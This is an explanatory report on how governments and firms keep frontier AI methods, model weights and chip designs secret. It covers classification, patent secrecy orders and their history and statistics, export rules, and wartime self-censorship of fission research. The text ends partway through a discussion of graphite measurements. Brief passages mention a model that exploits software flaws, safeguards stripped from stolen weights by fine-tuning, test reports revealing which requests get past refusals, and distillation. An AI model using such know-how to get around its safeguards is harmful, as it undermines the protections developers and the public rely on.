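# Secrecy and Publication Controls on Frontier AI Methods, Model Weights and Hardware Designs

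## What governments try to keep secret, and the legal means they have

Governments use secrecy and publication controls on frontier AI to stop or delay the spread of technical knowledge about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. This knowledge includes research methods, the trained models, the designs of the chips that run them and the findings of safety tests. The controls, most of which predate modern AI, range from classifying a government document as "Top Secret" to requiring a company to get a licence before it sends a file abroad.

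Governments use these measures because the same knowledge can serve people with opposed purposes. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, far outpaced humans at finding and exploiting new software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A hospital's security staff can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but a hostile intelligence service can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The White House followed in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get strong models where appropriate, and developers may let the government examine those models before anyone else outside the company gets them.

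Nobody can take back knowledge once it is public, and US classification rules make some allowance for this. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may reclassify information they have declassified and released only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. A paper file in one archive might meet that condition, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded would not.

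### What there is to withhold

An algorithmic method is a technique for building, training or running a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the word "algorithm" broadly, including the network's basic architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the balance between model size and training data. The paper measures a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs an amount of computation C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation. The gain can depend on C, because some methods help mainly at large scale. The same secret may therefore be worth much more to a laboratory with a very large data centre than to one without.

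Whoever learns such a method can train the same model for less money, or a better one for the same money. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add that some methods could give models new abilities. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that developers have to run experiments to find a method and check that it works. Someone who learns an existing method saves on this research, including the computing power the experiments use. But they still need chips, data and engineers who can make the method work in a real training run.

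How much methods matter relative to chips is partly an empirical question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training computation, from progress shared across the field, and from advantages particular to one developer. Computation accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the earliest period and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. Over that time, the computation used to train the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

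Below the frontier, however, the computation that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, and the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from each unit of computation as small developers did. Judging by these figures, a secret method is most useful to someone who wants to reach an existing level of ability with little computation, and less useful to someone who wants to lead. The "developer" effect, though, also reflects good datasets, skilled engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. The measure of computation covers only model size and the amount of training data, so it leaves out the computation a model uses while working on an answer. The data end in March 2025.

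Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who has them and knows the architecture can run the model without repeating the research or training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, all of which a thief avoids. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, a competitor could reuse stolen weights, train them further or sell access to them at negligible extra cost. Running the model still requires people with the right skills and suitable chips, though far fewer chips than training took.

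Safeguards offer little protection after a theft. Many are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* cites research that removed them with relatively few training examples while preserving the model's abilities. Stealing the weights does not automatically give the thief the methods needed to train the next model. These are descriptions of what a thief could do, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

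Chip designs and manufacturing know-how depend far more on physical plant. A design specifies a chip's circuits, and manufacturing know-how covers the materials, machine settings and process steps that turn the design into a working chip. A rival with only the design would still need a fabrication plant able to make features as small as the design requires, the machines inside it, staff who have learned to run them with few defects, and facilities to test and package the chips. It might try an older plant and accept a slower chip. Barnett and Scher list the size of that slowdown as an open research question, asking whether it would be closer to 1.3 times or 5 times. They also leave open how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100.

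Developers and governments run safety tests to reduce harm, but the results can also help attackers. A test report may show that a model can plan an intrusion, or which requests get past its refusals. The developer can use the report to fix the model, but an attacker can use it to choose a model and a method of attack, provided the attacker has access to that model. If the test found a flaw in other software, the attacker may not need the model, only the skill to exploit the flaw before the software's owner installs a patch. Under the June 2026 order, the government's tests of cyber ability are classified, and officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

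### The legal means

US law provides six main ways to withhold AI methods, model weights and hardware designs. The 2009 executive order governs classification and also mentions pre-publication review. The order of June 2026 covers pre-release review of AI models. Patent secrecy orders rest on the patent statute's section on *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. Export licences come from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines what they cover. A company can also protect its own secrets, on conditions that *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out.

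| Means | Who decides | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Does it reach private work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated power | A reasonable expectation that disclosure would damage national security | Officials, contractors and others with authorized access | Usually up to 10 years, 25 if the information is sensitive enough; longer for some human sources and weapon designs | Only if the government owns, commissioned or controls the information |
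| Patent secrecy order | The Commissioner of Patents, on notice from a defence agency | The agency's opinion that publication would harm national security | The applicant and anyone who takes over the applicant's rights | Up to one year, renewable; longer in war or a declared emergency | Yes, once the inventor applies for a patent |
| Export licence | BIS | Sending a controlled item abroad, or releasing controlled technology to a foreign national | Exporters in the US, and holders of US-origin items anywhere | As long as the rules control the item | Yes, unless the information is already public |
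| Pre-publication review | The agency behind the author's nondisclosure agreement | The author's plan to publish | People who signed such an agreement | As the agreement provides | Only through the signature |
| Pre-release review | The developer chooses whether to take part; the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | A model's result on a classified test of cyber ability | Nobody; it is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Yes, with the developer's consent |
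| Trade secrecy | The company | Information that has value because others lack it, and reasonable precautions to guard it | Anyone who misappropriates the secret | Until the information is generally known or easy to find out | Yes |

Classification has the most formal procedures of the six but applies narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes its aim as keeping "government-held information" from unauthorized people and foreign nations. A training method that a company developed with its own staff and money is not government-held information. But if an agency's contractor, licensee or grantee produces something that seems to need classification, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Even then, officials may not classify basic scientific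 research that has no clear relation to national security, or use classification to restrain competition.

Nuclear law is the exception. Under the "born secret" doctrine, certain kinds of information are classified from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, even without a signature, contract or patent application.

Classification, pre-publication review and secrecy orders apply to most other private work only if the author has signed an agreement, does work for an agency or has filed a patent application. To stop an author who has done none of these, officials would generally have to seek a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional.

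A company can keep its methods secret without official permission. Barnett and Scher observe that commercial interest already keeps a growing share of algorithmic insights unpublished. The law backs this secrecy with penalties, including criminal ones under the Economic Espionage Act, but a method loses its trade secret protection once it is generally known. Classification, by contrast, survives a leak, so information can be on the front page of a newspaper and still be classified for the officials who handle it. A classified method may therefore stop being secret years before its classification term ends.

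### Publication, possession and access

Some of the means in the table control whether a text or file reaches the general public (publication), and some control who holds a copy (possession). A developer that runs its model as a hosted service can also control who may use the model without holding a copy (access).

A patent secrecy order mostly restricts publication, by forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention. Export rules mainly restrict who can possess a technology. For example, a company may need a licence to send a technical document to a customer in another country. Most export controls do not cover technology and software that are already public.

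A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Explaining the technology or letting someone look at it can count as a release, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting foreign colleague.

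Under BIS rules, a person who can access an encrypted file but has no key has not received the technology inside it, as long as the encryption meets set standards and nobody has deliberately stored the file in one of a listed group of countries. Sending the key requires authorization, as sending the file would, if the sender knows the key will give someone who needs a licence access to controlled technology.

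Access is the loosest of these arrangements for the user and the easiest for the developer to revoke. A customer of a hosted model sends a request over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights and run a private copy. Under the voluntary review of June 2026, access is given in stages, and the government may see a model first, followed by selected partners and then everyone else.

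A customer who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation, and so copy some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

Controlling access to a model also requires controlling who holds its weights. Monitoring how people use a model works only if every running copy is monitored, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a small number of physical sites, perhaps the data centre where the model was trained and a few others. *CloakLM*, by contrast, describes commercial models running on rented chips in shared data centres across many locations, with the same weights staying in place through millions of requests. Each additional site is another place where someone could copy the weights, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI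 Development* estimates that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

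## Patent secrecy orders from 1917 to today

To get a patent, an inventor must explain publicly how an invention works, in enough detail for a skilled person to build it. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for a limited time. Patents also encourage inventors to disclose details outside the patent document. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) point out in *Do patents enable disclosure?* that an inventor with a patent can describe the details at a trade exhibition or in a journal and still keep rivals from using them. While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor may not disclose the invention and does not get the patent.

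### The wartime programmes

The United States first authorized patent secrecy orders in 1917. That year's statute, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret and withhold the patent until the end of the war if disclosure might help the enemy.

Congress revived the power on 1 July 1940, shortly after the fall of France. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), which draws on wartime archives, reports that an inventor who broke an order at first lost only the patent rights. A year later, Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred inventors from applying abroad for patents on US inventions without permission, whether or not they had received an order.

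Examiners in the patent office's 65 divisions forwarded anything that touched on national defence to a new internal office, where staff from four wartime agencies read it. A recommendation from any one of the four agencies was enough to produce an order, and the inventor could not appeal. All four had to agree to lift an order, which could take two to six months. According to one official account from 1945, reviewers tended to leave orders in place out of caution.

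By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, about one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. In the broad category that included radar, between a quarter and a third of applications received orders. A new commissioner called the agencies together on 30 August 1945, and a general order lifted nearly all the restrictions on 30 November. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

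At the August meeting, officials worried that a peacetime secrecy law would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. Congress still passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which kept the wartime restrictions and penalties but limited each order to one year at a time and gave inventors a right to appeal.

### How an order works

The patent office screens every application, including provisional ones (preliminary filings that secure an early date). According to BlueIron IP's *What is the purpose of reviewing patent applications for national security*, the office does this to decide whether the applicant may file abroad, to spot inventions in which the Department of Energy or NASA may have property rights, and to find material that calls for secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes Robert Stoll, a former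 Commissioner of Patents, as saying that a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees do this work.

The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because it paid for the research. If it does, the head of the interested agency can have the invention kept secret on the grounds that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a purely private invention, the U.S. Code requires the commissioner to open the application to the defence agencies if disclosure "might" do harm, but an agency can require a secrecy order only if it concludes that disclosure "would" do harm. Every official who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment. Once an agency has called for an order, the commissioner must issue it.

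The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, notes that even the stricter test is easier to meet than the standard for classification, because a secrecy order requires only that release be "detrimental", not that it cause "damage". A 2010 Defense Department directive repeats the distinction between "might" and "would" but does not define "detrimental".

The patent office (USPTO) issues three types of secrecy order, described in its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The first covers technical data under export control. It lets the applicant use the data fairly widely and file patent applications in certain countries, but forbids any disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export. The second covers classified material, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material. The office issues the third type, a general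 secrecy order, when neither of the others fits.

Examination continues under all three. According to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013), examiners with security clearances review the applications in a secure location. The case stops once they find that the invention deserves a patent.

The security screening has to be quicker than ordinary examination because, since late 2000, the office has published applications 18 months after filing. The office's director, Squires (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that, as of February 2026, applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response. If security screening were left to ordinary examination, most applications would be public before anyone screened them.

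In peacetime, an order lapses after a year unless the agency states that the national interest still requires secrecy. If the agency does so, the commissioner must renew the order, and the statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The statute does not require the emergency to be related to the invention.

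#### Appeal and compensation

An inventor who objects can petition the patent office to lift the order or allow a particular disclosure, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. Formal appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office. Steve Hansen, a patent attorney, says in his video *Your patent sucks* (2026) that an inventor cannot go to court to have an order lifted. The USPTO expects few petitions, with its notice estimating about 5 a year to lift an order and about 20 to disclose something or modify the terms.

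The other remedy is compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order and for any use the government makes of the invention. The right to claim begins when the patent office tells the applicant that the application would be ready to become a patent if not for the order, and it ends six years after the patent issues. If the applicant and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the applicant can sue for the rest.

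Inventors seeking compensation for a secrecy order can struggle to prove their losses, because someone who has never been free to sell a product has no sales figures to show a judge. *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a summary by the law firm Sierra IP Law, describes two cases. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the court accepted that lost financing, lost licensing deals and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but the inventor got nothing after trial because the evidence of damage was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court held that the statute's compensation scheme was the only remedy, so an inventor could not argue instead that the government had taken property under the Fifth Amendment. Compensation is supposed to stand in for the exclusive rights the inventor would have had, but these cases suggest it is a poor substitute.

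#### Filing abroad and penalties

Secrecy orders affect few inventors, but the licensing requirement for foreign filing affects thousands. An inventor who wants to file in another country before filing in the United States needs a licence. A US application counts as a request for one, but many applicants do not want to wait. The patent office expects nearly 7,000 petitions a year for faster handling from people with no US application on file, and another 144 from people who filed abroad by mistake and want a licence after the fact.

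Someone who knowingly breaks an order risks the same maximum penalty as in 1941, a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The commissioner may also treat the application as abandoned from the moment of the breach. The applicant then loses every claim against the government over the invention, including the claim for compensation.

### How many orders, and for how long

The patent office releases yearly counts of secrecy orders to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) under the Freedom of Information Act, for fiscal years ending on 30 September. FAS reports on fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2011 show the total passing 5,000, and FAS counted 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) added the fiscal 2018 figures, and its *Invention Secrecy Activity* continues the series to fiscal 2024.

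The figures for fiscal 2025 come from weaker sources. Hansen gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors. An unsigned web article, bikepaths.vercel.app's *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), gives the same two figures and adds that the government imposed 102 orders and lifted 30. The article cites no source, and its date is earlier than the year it describes, so somebody presumably updated it. But its numbers fit the official series, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

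| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | not given |
| 2011 | 5,241 | 143 | not given | not given |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
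| 2025 (unconfirmed) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Few applicants receive a secrecy order. Squires reported 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, so that year's 102 orders equal about one per 4,700 applications. Fiscal 2024 had 356 orders, or closer to one per 1,300. IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year matches fiscal 2020 and 2021 but no year since.

Patent secrecy orders have a one-year term, but agencies renew nearly all of them, so in practice they are open-ended. The government lifted 30 orders in fiscal 2025, under 0.5% of those in force, and none in fiscal 2021.

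The government has sometimes lifted orders in large numbers, as it did in 1945, so that arithmetic is not a forecast. The number of orders in force also fell from 5,909 in 1993 to 4,915 in 2005, probably partly because the Cold War had ended, and has since grown by a third. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 on which the government had imposed and later lifted an order. In the sample they analysed, which excludes foreign owners, orders lasted 4.1 years on average, most often about one year and at most 23. These figures exclude orders still in force, so they understate how long a typical order lasts. Gross found that two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

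By the time an order ends, the invention may have little commercial value left. The government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the patent office said it had no record of any that had.

#### Private inventors, AI and chips

Officials call a secrecy order a "John Doe" order when it covers a private inventor's work that the government neither owned nor funded. The number of these orders varies widely. They made up 43 of the 85 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2018 but none of the 356 in fiscal 2024, so they did not contribute to the 2024 surge. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113.

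John Doe orders are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they stop private people from speaking about their own work. The Federation of American Scientists wrote after fiscal 2013 that nobody seemed to have challenged one in court on First Amendment grounds. Some recipients have instead fought their orders through publicity, as happened with the 1978 orders on cryptographic inventions.

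Neither the patent office's statistics nor the studies by Gross and by de Rassenfosse and colleagues identify an order on an AI method or an AI chip. The statistics sort orders by agency and type, not by technology, so they could not reveal one. The government has not released its current criteria. Among patents filed from 1982 to 2000 that had been under secrecy orders, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the most common classes included radar and radio antennas, ammunition and explosives. But a declassified list from 1971 shows that reviewers also considered restricting solar cells more than 20% efficient, computer-aided design and the rapid printing of photographs. An order on an AI chip would therefore be consistent with past practice, but there is no public evidence of one.

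### What secrecy delayed, and what it cost

Gross's study is the most thorough attempt to measure the effects. He matched the archives of three wartime agencies against nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979, and identified 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the probable total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The archives also list about 19,000 applications that officials reviewed but did not put under secrecy orders, which gave him a comparison group. He left out Manhattan Project patents because the mass lifting of secrecy orders in 1945 did not apply to them.

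Reviewers chose the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would not show the effect of secrecy itself. Secret patents later drew over one and a half times as many citations as others of the same class and year. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. Nearly all the orders ended together in late 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have spent five years in secret, while one filed in 1945 spent only months. He examined whether the gap between secret and ordinary patents filed in the same year changed with the filing year.

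Among firms with no contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran much of the government's military research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than those from 1940. Firms with contracts showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers. The difference came mostly from citations by patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, though the original ideas were still used later.

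Gross compared how often firms patented in a technical field before and after the war. Firms that had a larger share of their wartime filings in a field made secret were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted at least until 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts account for most of it. Patent data alone cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms.

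He had evidence on commercial sales from only one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched its product catalogues for 572 technical word stems from wartime patents. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference between them and stems from other patents had disappeared. Other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so the harm to the public is unclear.

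Gross's study is decent evidence that the orders kept inventions out of public print. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, and tracked their use in other patents and in the books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from ordinary ones. After the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. The study is weaker evidence that the orders were responsible, because wartime classification was also hiding related government work and the two effects are hard to separate. Word counts in public texts also cannot show what a foreign intelligence service learned by other means.

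#### The later period

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied a calmer time, using patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Because nobody can cite a secret invention, they counted how many new inventions cited the older patents that the secret invention had built on. They compared these with older patents that ordinary inventions had cited, matched by class, year and number of citations up to that moment.

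If secrecy does no harm, both groups should keep receiving citations at the same rate. For orders that lasted more than three years, the patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations, against an average of 3.31, a drop of 41%. The gap was 45% when the count was extended to five years after publication, so the lost work did not return once the order was lifted. A statistical model better suited to small counts gives a drop of 29%.

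Orders shorter than a year had no detectable effect, as expected if disclosure is what matters. In that period the office published nothing before it granted a patent, which took a median of 23 months, so a short order delayed no patent publication. The drop also appeared among companies that did no research for the Defense Department. These firms had less reason to expect secrecy orders, which makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to firms avoiding the patent office. Matching cannot rule out that secret inventions differed in some unrecorded way.

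Both studies measure the harm secrecy did to domestic inventors, but not what foreign rivals would have done with the information, which the orders are meant to prevent. A government weighing the harm against the benefit would therefore have an estimate of only the harm.

In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning the commercial returns of US firms. Companies and patent lawyers objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and push research away from the US patent system. A case of the kind they feared had occurred during the war, when the National Cash Register company risked losing its British patent rights because a US secrecy order barred it from pursuing an application there.

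### Britain and China

Britain and China have comparable powers, with different defaults. Under section 22 of Britain's Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can forbid publication of an application containing information of a kind the government has listed as sensitive. The government must review the ban within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. The ban stays until somebody lifts it, whereas an American order lapses unless renewed. American agencies rarely let an order lapse, so the difference may matter little in practice.

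Under China's patent law, inventions that concern national security or other major state interests go through a separate procedure that can still grant a patent but keeps it secret. The inventor then holds a right that is hard to use openly. Anyone who wants to file abroad for an invention made in China must first pass a secrecy examination, and an inventor who skips it cannot get a Chinese patent.

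### An example: a link between AI chips

Suppose an engineer in Oregon, working alone with her own money, designs a faster interconnect, the hardware that carries data between AI chips so that thousands of them can train one model together. She files a US patent application.

A screener notices that the same link could also be used in a military radar and refers the application to the Defense Department. Because the government has no stake in her work, an order requires the department to find that disclosure would be detrimental. The department makes that finding, and the patent office issues a John Doe order in the fourth month. According to USPTO.report, which reproduces the office's answers to common questions, she and her attorney each get a letter.

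According to a patent attorney's talk, *When the Government Takes and Hides your Invention*, the letter typically warns against disclosing the "subject matter" of the application without saying which parts are sensitive. Her application probably describes standard circuits alongside the new idea. She cannot be sure which of them she may still discuss with an investor, so the cautious course is to discuss none of it.

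Under an export-control order, an inventor may still be able to work with American partners and file in some allied countries. Under a general order, she would have to petition before showing the design to a chip manufacturer, and the Defense Department would decide.

The first order expires in month 16, two months before the office would have published her application. If the order ended there, it would have kept her from disclosing the invention for a year without delaying official publication, but the department renews it. An examiner with a clearance takes up the case. If it takes the average 27.9 months, she learns about two years after the order that her invention would otherwise have earned a patent. She cannot claim compensation until then. If the department thinks $400,000 would be just and she refuses to settle, it may pay her up to $300,000, and she can sue for more. By then she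 has had no customers and signed no licences, so she has little evidence to support her claim.

A secrecy order does not bind an engineer in Shenzhen who has the same idea independently, so he can publish it. During the war, officials could lift an order once they found that the enemy had comparable technology. Today the commissioner may lift one when the agency says that disclosure would no longer do harm, but someone has to notice that the order is no longer needed and ask for it to be lifted.

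### What never reaches the patent office

A secrecy order requires a patent application, so the Act does not cover a cheaper training method that a company keeps as a trade secret, even if the company shares it with a business partner or the method is stolen. Model weights are even less likely to be covered, because a developer can patent a training technique without submitting the trained model.

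The Act also does not apply to a researcher who posts a paper without filing a patent application. She can still apply later, because US law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file. A secrecy order issued at that point cannot keep secret what the paper disclosed.

Chip designers are somewhat more exposed to secrecy orders because they have more reason to seek patents. A rival can buy a chip and take it apart, so trade secrecy protects less of the design. A developer whose method runs inside its own data centre has less need for a patent. The Act therefore applies more readily to hardware than to the algorithmic methods that a government might most want to keep from a competitor.

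Heavier use of secrecy orders would widen this gap. Gross notes that firms might stop applying for patents to avoid the risk of an order, as officials feared in 1945. He adds that large firms which already rely on secrecy could gain, because an order on a smaller competitor's invention keeps that invention off the market. In AI, that would favour the biggest laboratories, and the government would see fewer of the methods it was trying to control.

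## Scientists' self-censorship and military review, 1939 to 1985

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began looking in 1933 for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard first patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Because the patent hid only his own work, he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other.

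Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his scheme for releasing energy was unworkable, as it was in the form he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also considered secrecy incompatible with science, which depends on open criticism.

### The fission papers

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, uncharged particles from atomic nuclei, could split uranium. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released.

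Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play it down, whereas Szilard thought it safer to assume one would happen. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication.

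Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

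Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the American bomb project, Smyth says the refusal was apparently prompted by a letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart, who worked from the cables, points to a press report of 24 February on the Washington group's work. The French took it as proof that the secret was already public, although the neutrons it described were a harmless side effect of fission. They had other reasons too. The proposal had come from two Central European refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department, and the French doubted that everyone would keep to it. They might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first, and they did not believe that papers circulated privately in four countries would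 stay out of Germany.

On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start the Soviet programme.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and American physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to address secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation by publishing. The only answer came in April 1940 from an admiral attending as an observer, who said the scientists might censor themselves.

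By then Szilard was already withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. The editor signed a receipt for it (Tate, 1940). Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He also agreed to delay publication.

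The self-censorship still had obvious gaps. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. The physicists had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a censorship committee through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking for papers on fission before publication. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small group of researchers. Restricted papers would eventually be published with their original dates and a note recognizing their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission,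 with no government participation.

France was collapsing when Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such scheme. The field was also small enough for one committee to read everything. Neither condition lasted long in later attempts at voluntary review.

Government secrecy soon replaced self-censorship. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, finds that civilian scientists began the strict compartmentalization of military research, under which people learn only what their own task requires, to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The Army then applied the rule throughout the Manhattan Project, where it delayed work at least once and allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge. Fermi said in 1955 that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by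 physicists, and mostly by Szilard (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

### What the graphite silence achieved

The withholding of carbon's neutron capture cross section became the standard example of successful scientific secrecy. Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. The capture cross section expresses the chance that a nucleus absorbs a neutron as an area. For carbon it is a few millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

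In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's capture cross section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured 7.5 millibarns for carbon and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. The German programme turned to heavy water and never had enough of it.

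Weart wrote that publishing the American value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and Quist wrote that the German effort might have been significantly different. On this account, Fermi's paper would have corrected a mistake that Bothe made.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the mistake. They went back to the German reports and recalculated both sides' results. Bothe had placed a neutron source in a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. He then used the formula

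σ_capture = 1 / (3 N² σ_scatter L²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σ_scatter is the cross section for neutrons that bounce off carbon. Bothe and Fermi both used a scattering value of about 4 barns, from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935. The modern value for these conditions is 4.93. Because scattering is in the denominator, a value that is too low makes capture look too high, by roughly a fifth here.

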